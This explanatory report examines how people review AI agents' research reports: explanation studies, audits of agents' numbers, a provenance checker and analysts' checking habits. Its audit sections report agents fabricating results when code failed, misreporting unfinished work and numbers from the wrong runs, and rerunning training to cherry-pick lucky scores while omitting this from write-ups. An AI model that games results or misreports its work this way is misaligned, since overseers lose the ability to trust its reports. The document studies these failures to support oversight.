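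The forty figures may also be much weaker evidence than they appear. The agent that retrained the email-sorting model could report the old and new models' accuracy on each of 20 types of email. All forty figures would come from the same test set, so if the new model had seen some of those emails in training, its 20 scores could all be too high. The reviewer wouldn't discover this by tracing every figure to the log. But she could use the breakdown to check that the 20 scores, weighted by the number of emails of each type, average to the overall 93.0%. An implausibly large gain on one type might also show her where to look for test emails that had leaked into the training data.

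## Explanations that raise acceptance of wrong answers

Besides figures, an agent's report usually contains reasons, such as a paragraph on how the agent split the data and why the result should hold for new cases. Many researchers hoped explanations like these would reduce overreliance. A reviewer who reads only "the new model is better" must accept or reject the claim as it stands, but a reviewer who also sees the reasons might notice a bad one and reject the result.

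An agent's reasons help a reviewer judge its report only if she examines them. If she treats their presence as a sign of competence, she will accept more wrong reports along with the right ones. Experiments have found both better judgment and greater acceptance of wrong reports.

### Early experiments

Early studies seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. But in the studies that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI alone had done better than people working with it. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, advice and explanations raised their accuracy only to about 75%, still well below the AI's, so almost anything that made them agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

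Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 participants. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with help from a classifier that was correct on 84% of them. Others answered 20 law school admission questions with help from a model that was correct on 65%. Some people in each group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the classifier. For the law school questions, it was a sentence or two arguing for the answer, which the researchers had prepared with the help of a test-preparation book.

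The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations made no measurable difference. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted words to explain its answer. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right but, on two of the three tasks, less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so in the overall score, a gain of 1 percentage point on those would cancel out a loss of about 5 points on the other eight.

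On beer reviews, participants who saw highlights chosen by a person weren't significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence, but more of them found the AI's assistance useful (70% compared with 57%).

Book reviews were the exception, as explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those particular reviews correctly on their own, and participants learned the right answer after each review, so they may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and started to discount its advice. Reviewers of agent reports rarely get such quick feedback.

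Highlighted words reveal little about how a model works, so showing people more of its workings might help them catch more errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. In the first experiment, some participants saw the model's formula, which added or subtracted a fixed amount for each bathroom, square foot and so on. Others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but every version gave the same predictions, so only the presentation varied.

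People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, even when doing so would have made them more accurate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who saw the formula corrected these mistakes less than people who didn't, even though it could have helped them see the cause, since it added the same amount for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

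The researchers suspected that the extra detail kept people from noticing how odd the apartments were. In the fourth experiment, they added text pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected more of the model's mistakes in the third experiment, where they made an estimate before seeing the model. A long account of an agent's methods could similarly distract a reviewer from something in plain view, such as a test set of only 40 patients.

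### A robot that explained itself in numbers

People can also trust an explanation they don't understand. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a study in which people with and without a background in AI watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots behaved identically, but each had a different commentary. The first robot's commentary justified its actions in plain English, the second's was in English without justification, and the third's consisted only of numbers.

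The numbers were Q-values, which a robot trained by reinforcement learning uses to choose its next action. Each Q-value estimates how much reward the robot will eventually collect if it takes a particular action now. If the value is 4.1 for going left and 2.7 for going right, the robot goes left. The values don't show why left is better. Participants couldn't tell which action the robot would choose either, because nobody told them what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to.

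People with and without a background in AI both put unwarranted faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. Those with a background in AI associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking. They found the numeric robot the hardest to understand but judged it more intelligent, and some felt that mathematics had "an aura of intelligence". Many also expected to be able to use the numbers later, perhaps to diagnose faults, though they couldn't yet make sense of them. Those without a background in AI took how hard the robot was to understand as a sign of intelligence, and one referred to the "cryptic incomprehensibility" of its language.

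The researchers hadn't meant to mislead anyone. Ehsan and Riedl call such unintended harms "explainability pitfalls", to distinguish them from designs that trick users on purpose.

Ehsan and Riedl's evidence is mostly participants' comments, and they do not report the size of the effect. Participants also had no result to accept or reject, so the study covers their beliefs but not their decisions. It seems to conflict with Eriksson's experiment, in which an irrelevant equation had no clear effect on people with technical degrees. One possible reason is that a mathematician can see that an equation has nothing to do with a study of food sharing, whereas the Q-values were genuine, and people trained in AI know that such systems use numbers to make decisions. If so, a column of raw training statistics in an agent's report could reassure an engineer who never works out what they mean.

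### When explanations help

An explanation only helps readers who think it is worth using. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied the effort needed to do a task and to use an explanation. When the task was hard, people used the explanations and overrelied less than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overrelied more. Paying a bonus for doing the task properly reduced overreliance. The researchers conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice.

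These results fit the checking model. A clear explanation of a hard problem lowers c, the effort of checking, and a bonus raises L, the loss a reviewer avoids by finding an error. If the task is easy, c is already low, so an explanation can't reduce it much. That may be partly why explanations didn't improve people's judgements of beer reviews, which took only about 17 seconds each.

But an explanation may also lower p, the reviewer's estimate of the chance of an error. The hospital's reviewer skipped an hour-long check when she put the error rate at 4%. If an explanation cut the check to half an hour, she would do it. But if the explanation also reassured her enough to lower her estimate to 2%, she would expect the check to save only 0.4 hours and would accept the report unchecked.

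Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, offers some evidence that written reasons can help people tell good advice from bad. In the experiment, 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions on 25 subjects. They gave a probability for each option, saw advice from a GPT-3.5 model, and then revised their probabilities. Just over half of the students also saw a written justification. Zhang measured how far they moved towards the advice as

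weight on advice = (revised − initial) / (1 − initial)

where both terms are the probability the student gave to the advised answer. A student who raised it from 40% to 70% would have given the advice a weight of 0.5.

Justifications had no significant effect on the average weight students gave the advice. Zhang then compared the weight given to correct and incorrect advice, adjusting for how likely students initially thought the advised answer was. Students who saw justifications gave correct advice about 0.07 more weight than incorrect advice. Students who saw only the answer gave it about 0.02 more, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was only just significant, and Zhang hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs confirming.

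The students' bigger problem was relying on the model too little. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 42% for their own first answers, and they would have scored better by giving its advice much more weight.

### Explanations written by language models

The classifiers in the early experiments could only highlight words, but a language model can write a fluent defence of almost any answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each participant judged 15 answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs a search tool ranked most relevant, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

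| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 59% |
| Discrimination | 65 points | 65 points | 39 points |

The last three rows are estimates that follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

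Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), but people who read explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people who had the article. The explanations misled people most when the answer listed or summarised several facts, as an agent's main conclusions usually do. Accuracy on simple answers, such as a location, was similar in all three groups.

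People who read explanations were no less confident in their judgements than the other groups. They rated their trust in the AI that had extracted the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group with the full article, though they didn't trust the explanations more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. They seem to have taken the existence of an explanation as evidence that the answers were good.

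Most of the extra errors appear to come from people accepting answers more readily, not from being worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. d′, the signal detection measure of that ability, was about 2.0 with the full article and slightly lower, at 1.8, with the explanations. If people with the article had lowered their standard until they accepted 98% of the right answers, they would have accepted about 54% of the wrong ones, close to the 59% accepted by people with the explanations. This calculation uses group averages and is especially uncertain when people reject very few right answers. But if it is roughly correct, telling readers to be stricter would have helped.

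The study's design probably made the explanations more harmful. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer. They also couldn't open the article, so they had little besides the explanation to help them judge the answer. A reviewer could be in a similar position if an agent defends its own result and she can't access the data or has no time to look at it.

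*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied how people decide when to overrule an AI. The researchers chose questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, including reading comprehension, logic puzzles and transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving someone. Forty-six people saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a brief explanation. Across 122 questions, they adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and still did so 61% of the time when it was wrong.

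Seeing the suggestions didn't make people less accurate, however.

| | People without help | People who saw suggestions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 46 questions the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy on the 76 questions the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

Only the first gain was significant. The questions the AI got wrong were also hard for people, so most participants would have missed them anyway. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of explanations, because no participant saw the AI's suggestions without them.

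Xu and colleagues then read individual questions to find out where the suggestions had helped. They helped most when they made an answer easy to verify. In a long story, for instance, a suggested answer gave people something specific to look for, so they could find the relevant passage. On tedious problems that a careful person could solve alone, people sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion to avoid the work. This agrees with what Vasconcelos et al. found about effort, but it rests on a reading of several dozen cases, not a controlled comparison.

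Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When Xu and colleagues prepared the transcripts of possible deception, they removed the models' reasoning because it would have made the deception too easy to detect. However, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research showing that a chain of thought often fails to capture how a model reached its answer. Reviewers have good reason to investigate if an agent's chain of thought mentions dropping inconvenient patients from the data, but finding nothing suspicious there is much weaker evidence that the analysis is sound.

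### Testing an answer or describing it

Most of these results can be explained by whether the explanation lets the reader test the answer or only describes it. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations are useful only as far as they help people verify what an AI has told them. Retrieved passages do this because a reader can compare an extracted fact with the article's words. The apartment formula described how the model arrived at a price, but readers couldn't tell from the formula alone whether the price was right. The unlabelled Q-values didn't give readers a way to check the answer or a usable description of it.

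Studies of written arguments have had mixed results. Bansal and colleagues showed people short arguments for an AI's answers to multiple-choice questions, and the arguments made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Zhang also tested short arguments for multiple-choice answers, and these seem to have helped people recognise correct advice. The difference may lie in how the arguments were produced. Bansal and colleagues wrote a plausible case for every answer the AI might suggest, including wrong ones. Zhang had the model reason step by step before choosing an answer, so a wrong answer would often have come with a visible mistake in the reasoning. However, the studies also differed in many other ways, and Zhang's result is tentative.

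In general, reasons are evidence for a result only if they would probably have looked worse had the result been wrong. Bayes' rule shows how much they should change a reviewer's mind:

odds after = odds before × (share of right reports with such reasons) / (share of wrong reports with such reasons)

Suppose 90% of an agent's reports are right, so the odds that a given report is right are 9 to 1. If 95% of its right reports and 90% of its wrong ones contain a convincing methods paragraph, finding one raises the odds only to 9.5 to 1, or about 90.5%. Now suppose the reviewer runs a check that 98% of right reports pass but only 20% of wrong ones do. A pass raises the odds to about 44 to 1, or 98%. The check should reassure her far more than the paragraph does, even if the paragraph is more pleasant to read.

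Readers may also think an explanation covers more than it does. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people different kinds of explanation for simple models and tested whether they understood what each one conveyed and realised what it left out. People most often over-interpreted the kinds they understood best, such as a ranking of how much each factor mattered. For example, a ranking of what matters to a model overall doesn't explain why the model made a particular decision. People who over-interpreted an explanation also tended to be overconfident.

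The distinction between testing and describing is a post hoc way of organising these results. None of the experiments varied only whether an explanation let readers test the answer. Irons and colleagues came closest, but their written explanations, unlike the retrieved passages, also recommended a verdict, which alone could have raised acceptance. Whether an explanation allows testing also depends on the reader, since a short proof lets a mathematician test a theorem but is only a description to most other people.

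### An agent's methods paragraph

Suppose the hospital's agent writes: "We trained the new model on two years of appointments, tuned it by cross-validation and evaluated it on a held-out test set to guard against overfitting." Cross-validation means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest, and overfitting means learning quirks of the training data that don't apply to new cases. The agent is describing good practice, and it may all be true. But the agent could have written the same sentence if it had tested the old model on different appointments, which would make the comparison between the two models worthless.

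The agent could instead make statements that the reviewer can test.

| Description | Testable statement | How the reviewer can test it |
|---|---|---|
| "We used a held-out test set." | "We scored both models on the same 1,200 appointments." | Compare the appointment numbers in the two files of predictions |
| "We guarded against leakage." | "No patient in the test data appears in the training data." | Search the two datasets for shared patient numbers |
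| "The new model performs strongly." | "Predicting that every patient will attend would score 86%." | Count the attended appointments in the test data |

The last statement could help her check the result and could also change her view of it. If 86% of patients attended, predicting that every patient would attend would have been right 86% of the time. The old model's 87.9% was only 1.9 points better than that, while the new model's 91.4% is 5.4 points better.

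More detail doesn't necessarily make a methods paragraph more testable. Five extra sentences on how the agent tuned the model wouldn't help the reviewer find out whether the comparison was fair. They might still make the report more persuasive, since Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that length by itself made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying.

Testable statements can also be false. An agent can write that no patient appears in both datasets without checking, and a reviewer who doesn't check either may find the sentence just as reassuring. She has to run the search herself, or at least have someone other than the agent run it. If she has time for only one check, she should compare the appointment numbers.

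## Errors in the numbers that AI agents report

A number in an agent's report can mislead a reviewer in four main ways. The table shows four ways the hospital agent could have come to report that its new model classifies 91.4% of test appointments correctly.

| Type of error | Where the 91.4% came from | Would a search of the logs find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The evaluation crashed, and the agent made up a figure | Only by coincidence |
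| Misattributed | It is the new model's accuracy on its training data | Yes |
| Selectively reported | It is the best of ten training runs, which averaged 90.2% | Yes |
| Correct but unable to support the conclusion | The new model did score 91.4%, but on easier appointments than the old model | Yes |

If the agent picked the best of ten runs, the new model probably still beats the old one's 87.9%, but by about 2.3 points instead of 3.5. In the other three cases, the reviewer can't tell whether the new model is better.

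### How often agents' reports fail an audit

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Code, a coding agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by having it run experiments for ten machine-learning research tasks. In eight of them, the agent reported results that came from synthetic or placeholder data. Later papers cite this as a failure rate of about 80%, but with only ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%.

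The errors often started when the agent's code failed to run, for example because a software package was missing. The agent then made up plausible results and didn't report the failure, even when its instructions explicitly told it not to fabricate anything.

Some of the invented numbers looked wrong. One expert reviewer noticed a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should score about 0.5. But the human reviewers mostly read the papers, and an automated judge that also inspected the code and logs found more cases of invented numbers than they did.

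*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer agents on harder work. It asked nine of the leading agents in August 2026 to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each paper, a scientist proposed the direction and set the standard that a follow-up had to meet. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, judged every submission with access to the agent's paper, code and logs. Its integrity criteria included whether the reported numbers could be traced to the logs. The agents knew these rules in advance and had no time limit.

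Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity audit. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. No submissions from Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 or GLM 5.3 passed. Pass rates can change quickly with new models, as they did between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

The audit was strict, but that doesn't explain most of the failures. To pass, a submission had to meet all of its roughly 18 criteria, so an agent with an independent 5% chance of failing each one would fail the audit about 60% of the time. But when Lee and colleagues lowered the passing threshold to 90% of the criteria, the six agents with no passing submissions still had none.

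The 84% failure rate is close to the 80% in *MLR-Bench*, but the failures were different. The judge found hard-coded results presented as computed ones in only 2 of the 135 submissions. More often, the paper didn't match the code (90 submissions), the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence (85) or the paper reported work that the agent hadn't completed (68). Some of these discrepancies were small, such as a claim of ten repeated runs when there had been nine. Agents may have become less prone to inventing whole experiments, but the benchmarks' tasks and judging differ too much to establish a trend.

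A correct number can support a false conclusion. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a second program that checked whether every run on the launcher's list had finished. The check correctly reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, but the four missing experiments had never been on the list. A reviewer who saw "41/41" in a report would probably be reassured.

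Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 submissions and found that agents had accepted weak evidence about their own work in 58 of them.

Agents can also report their work honestly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes two case studies in which reviewers found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agent also supplied a script to reproduce every result. Seven of 11 survey respondents had predicted that the agent would cherry-pick results or try analyses until one looked good. Two case studies are too few to estimate how often agents report honestly.

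### Real numbers in the wrong place

A failed audit doesn't show whether the agent invented a number or took it from the wrong run. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two errors using the submissions from *Into the Unknown*, whose complete working files are public.

In the judge's verdicts, submissions failed 52% of the checks on whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers were traceable, but only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values.

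Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were either settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the other 211 to a result that matched the paper's description. They found 47 in the agent's files only as the value of something else, and couldn't find 6 at all. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that were likely to be traceable. After adjusting for this, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files, but only as the value of something else.

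| What the paper reported | What the value was in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A fidelity (a measure of accuracy) of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline it was competing with |
| An average over three runs | The result of one run |
| A result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |
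| A multiplier of 1.57 | A line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

The labels seem fairly reliable. A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 45. Both annotators belonged to the research team, though neither saw the results the team's software had produced for each number.

However, the 81% is weaker evidence against fabrication than it seems, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented one would usually match one of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed this by shifting real numbers by seven units in the last digit, so that 91.4 would become 92.1. They found that 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. The annotators put a similar share of the unsupported numbers, 47 of 53 (89%), in the "wrong source" group, so the split might have looked much the same if the agents had invented all 53.

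The individual cases are better evidence. The multiplier of 1.57 may well match the timer by coincidence, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found only a few such matches with unrelated lines. When a method's reported fidelity matches its competitor's to four digits, that looks much more like a mix-up. So misattribution is probably common, but the true share could be well below four in five.

Some of the six missing numbers also had innocent explanations. A few came from earlier literature, and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing without saving them.

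### Tracing numbers automatically

The obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for each reported value. This test accepted nearly all traceable numbers, but also 87% to 95% of unsupported ones, depending on the sample. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that tests each number's provenance, meaning the run, data and code that produced it. The checker applies fixed rules in five steps, without a language model.

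1. It extracts each number from the paper along with the words around it, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and numbers with only one significant digit.
2. It lists every number in the agent's result files, with the labels attached to it. It ignores the agent's notes, code and drafts, because a number in a draft isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
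3. It finds the entries that round to the reported value, so that 0.9138 would match 91.4%.
4. It scores how well the labels on each matching entry fit the words around the number in the paper.
5. It repeats the search with ten slightly different values, called decoys, to see whether the match could be a coincidence.

The score in the fourth step is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where C is the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper and E the set of words in the entry's labels. The numerator counts the words they share, and C ∪ E contains every word that is in either set. Suppose the hospital agent's sentence has 14 meaningful words and the right entry has 5, of which 4 are shared ("new", "model", "test" and "accuracy"). The two sets contain 15 different words between them, and the score is 4 / (√15 × √14), or about 0.28. An entry for the old model's training accuracy might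 share only "model" and "accuracy", which gives about 0.13.

The checker certifies a number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high. For 91.4%, the decoys would be 91.2%, 91.6% and so on, from 90.4% to 92.4%. The threshold is low enough that the old model's training accuracy could pass if the right entry were missing.

In practice, the checker rarely certified a number that the annotators hadn't traced. It certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers, and the annotators had traced 78 of those (92%, 95% interval 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before labelling anything, so they couldn't have tuned them to fit the answers. In eight submissions set aside for a final test, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable.

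The checker's weakness is that it leaves many numbers undecided. In the final test, it certified an estimated 23% of the numbers as traceable, though most of the rest were traceable too. For a paper with 100 numbers, those results imply roughly the following:

| | Traceable | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| Not certified | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

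A certified number has about a 4% chance of being unsupported, compared with 43% for an uncertified number and 34% for numbers overall. A reviewer who rejected every uncertified number would therefore reject more supported numbers than unsupported ones. The checker often fails to certify supported numbers because a sentence reports several results, which reduces the overlap in words, or because the files contain many similar values with similar labels.

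At three minutes per number, the checker would cut the time spent tracing this paper's numbers by hand from five hours to just under four. It would not catch flawed experimental designs. For example, it would certify the 91.4% even if the old model had been tested on harder appointments.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the 135 submissions, leaving out mainly those with very large files.

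| Agent | Passed the audit (of 15) | Numbers per paper | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 28 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 104 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 151 | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 130 | 17% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 159 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 236 | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 140 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 104 | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 179 | 8% |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap between the two OpenAI agents and the others to how traceable their numbers are, not to how easy their files are to read. Their evidence is that the checker recognised about half of the traceable numbers in their labelled sample, whether or not GPT-5.6 Sol had written the paper. That can't be quite right, because a checker that recognised only half of an agent's traceable numbers could certify at most about half of all its numbers, and this one certified 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol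 and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. These two agents probably also label their results more clearly, which would make the difference in traceability look larger than it is.

GPT-6 Astra also reported far fewer numbers per paper than any other agent, though the checker covered only four of its papers. Reporting few numbers isn't enough to make them traceable, since Claude Opus 4.8 reported as many per paper as GPT-5.6 Sol but had only 8% of them certified.

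Claude Opus 5.5 scored well with the judge but badly with the checker. The judge applied only two or three criteria about traceable numbers to each submission, so its scores may mostly reflect headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that this agent reports its headline numbers correctly and is less accurate with the rest, but they would need more labelled numbers to confirm this. If they are right, a reviewer who spot-checks only the abstract would get too favourable an impression of the agent's paper.

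### A language model as verifier, and a second judge

A language model might trace numbers better than fixed rules can. Alfaqeeh and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to label each number using the text around it, the three best-matching entries from the files and the annotators' written guide.

| | Checker | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | 49% | 95% |
| Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) | 13% | 36% |
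| Discrimination | 36 points | 59 points |

The language model accepted almost three times as many unsupported numbers as the checker, and all the ones it accepted were misattributed. But it was also much better at recognising good numbers, so it was better overall at telling good numbers from unsupported ones. On the 129 numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, each method was right about 89% of the numbers it accepted (51 of 57 for the checker and 91 of 102 for the language model).

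The methods work best together. When both accepted a number, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases. The two methods aren't fully independent, though, because the language model depended on the checker to find the three entries.

Automated verifiers are also improving quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well language models detect errors in policy research. In July 2026, one model caught 99% of errors in papers with a single error, whereas the best models eighteen months earlier caught about 30% of errors. Tracing a number through thousands of log entries is a different task, so the 99% doesn't apply to it directly, but a newer language model might well accept fewer than 36% of unsupported numbers.

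The audit's judge was itself a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which was also the agent with the most passes. To test whether the verdicts depended on the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 rejudge 30 of the submissions with the same criteria. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight agents (those whose developers publish the models) last, so favouritism by GPT-6 Astra doesn't seem to explain OpenAI's lead. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference could be due to chance.

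If the second judge had disagreed at the same rates on all 135 submissions, it would have passed about 50 instead of 21. This rough extrapolation from a small sample suggests that most submissions would fail under either judge, but the exact failure rate of 84% is much less certain.

### The best of several runs

Selective reporting is easiest to see in an agent's working records. In a test called InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch AI compared their inventions with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

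*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, struggled, then repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention them.

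Claude Fable 5's method turned out to bring no improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from the human researchers' method. This figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye excluded the gains from reruns and accounted for the method's slowing of training.

The size of this kind of inflation is predictable. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order in which the model sees the data, so repeated runs of the same method get different scores. Suppose an agent trains the hospital's model ten times and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The chance that all ten fall below a given level is

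P(best of ten < x) = Φ(x)¹⁰

where x is the level, measured in standard deviations above the average, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single run falls below it. The best run has an even chance of exceeding x when Φ(x)¹⁰ = 0.5, which means Φ(x) = 0.933 and x = 1.5. The expected value is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best of ten runs should beat the average by 1.54 × 0.8, or about 1.2 points, with no real improvement.

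Suppose an agent runs a new method ten times and compares the best result with a single run of the old method. If the two methods are equally good, each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest, so the old method has the highest score only one time in eleven.

| Runs of the new method | Expected lead of the best run over the average | Chance that the new method appears to win |
|---|---|---|
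| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 points | 67% |
| 5 | 0.9 points | 83% |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 91% |
| 50 | 1.8 points | 98% |

The inflation is larger if the agent can pick a different run for each dataset, as the agents in InnovationEval did. Suppose it tests each run on four datasets, and luck on one is unrelated to luck on the others. If it chooses the single run with the best average score, good and bad luck partly cancel out, and the expected inflation of that average is about 0.6 points. If it chooses the best run separately for each dataset, the expected inflation is 1.2 points on each dataset, and therefore also on the average.

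A model's score can vary even if nobody retrains it. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran the same language model with the same instructions on the same 150 maths problems ten times. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0% and averaged 83.9%, so reporting only the best run would have added about 2 points to the average. Arnob works for a software company and tested a single model, but the result is close to what the formula predicts for scores with that much spread.

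The margin of error around a single score doesn't account for the gain from picking the best of ten runs. An agent can fairly keep the best run if it then tests that run on fresh data and reports the new score. If the ten runs were equally good, the new score should fall to about their average.

### Why the number itself gives no warning

The expert who noticed a score of 0.65 for random sampling needed only general knowledge, because the number was implausible. Numbers that are attributed to the wrong method or selected from several results rarely look odd. A baseline's fidelity would also be plausible for the proposed method, and the best of ten scores is one the model really achieved. Both have the right units and a believable number of digits, and both appear in the logs.

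A reviewer who searches the logs for a value may therefore think she has checked it when she has learned very little. In the final test of the checker, about 66% of all numbers were traceable, compared with about 69% of those whose value appeared somewhere in the files and about 95% of those the checker certified. In the checking model, searching the logs has a very low c but also a low d.

To check the hospital's 91.4%, she would have to read which model and which appointments the log entry describes. That could show that the agent had attributed the number to the wrong model or appointments. It wouldn't show that the agent had reported only the best of ten runs, because the log entry for that run would match the agent's description. She would need to look for the other nine runs, which may be in a folder that the report doesn't mention.

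## How people check analyses made by AI

Researchers have only recently begun to record what people do when they check an AI's analysis, and most of their studies are small.

### The procedure first, then the data

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts at a large software company check work by Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that writes and runs code. The analysts could read the AI's explanation and code, and browse tables of the original, intermediate and final data. They thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens. Eight of the ten analyses contained an error. In one, the AI had to find how many of the products bought in November were later returned, and it counted units instead of distinct products.

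Gu and colleagues distinguish checks of the procedure (what the AI did) from checks of the data (whether the values make sense). Participants began 41 of their 52 reviews with the procedure. On 31 occasions they noticed a possible problem but hadn't yet confirmed an error. They examined the data next on 17 of those occasions, 13 of them after looking at the procedure.

Starting with the procedure makes sense because an explanation is quick to read and shows which data matter, but an analyst who follows the AI's reasoning can also adopt its mistakes. One participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the November answer should look like, then accepted the answer because it matched. Another said they would feel confident if the percentages for each film genre added up to 100. In that task, the AI had calculated the percentages the wrong way round, and its wrong figures did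 add up to 100 for each genre.

### Why a clean result may never get a second look

If people check the data mainly when something looks wrong, they may miss errors that leave the report looking normal. In 18 of the 52 reviews, the researchers did not record the participant noticing a possible problem. Only 13 of the 52 reviews were of correct analyses, so at least five of those 18 were of flawed ones.

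Suppose a reviewer has a data check that would find 80% of errors, but she runs it only when a report looks odd, and 30% of errors make a report look odd. She will catch 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% of errors. A perfect data check would raise that only to 30%, because she wouldn't run it on the other reports. In the checking model, the d of her whole routine depends more on what triggers a check than on how good the check is.

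The analysts were probably more alert than most reviewers because, unlike a manager reading routine reports, they had some warning that the AI could be wrong. Gu and colleagues told them that an intern was unsure of the AI's answer, and the practice task contained an error.

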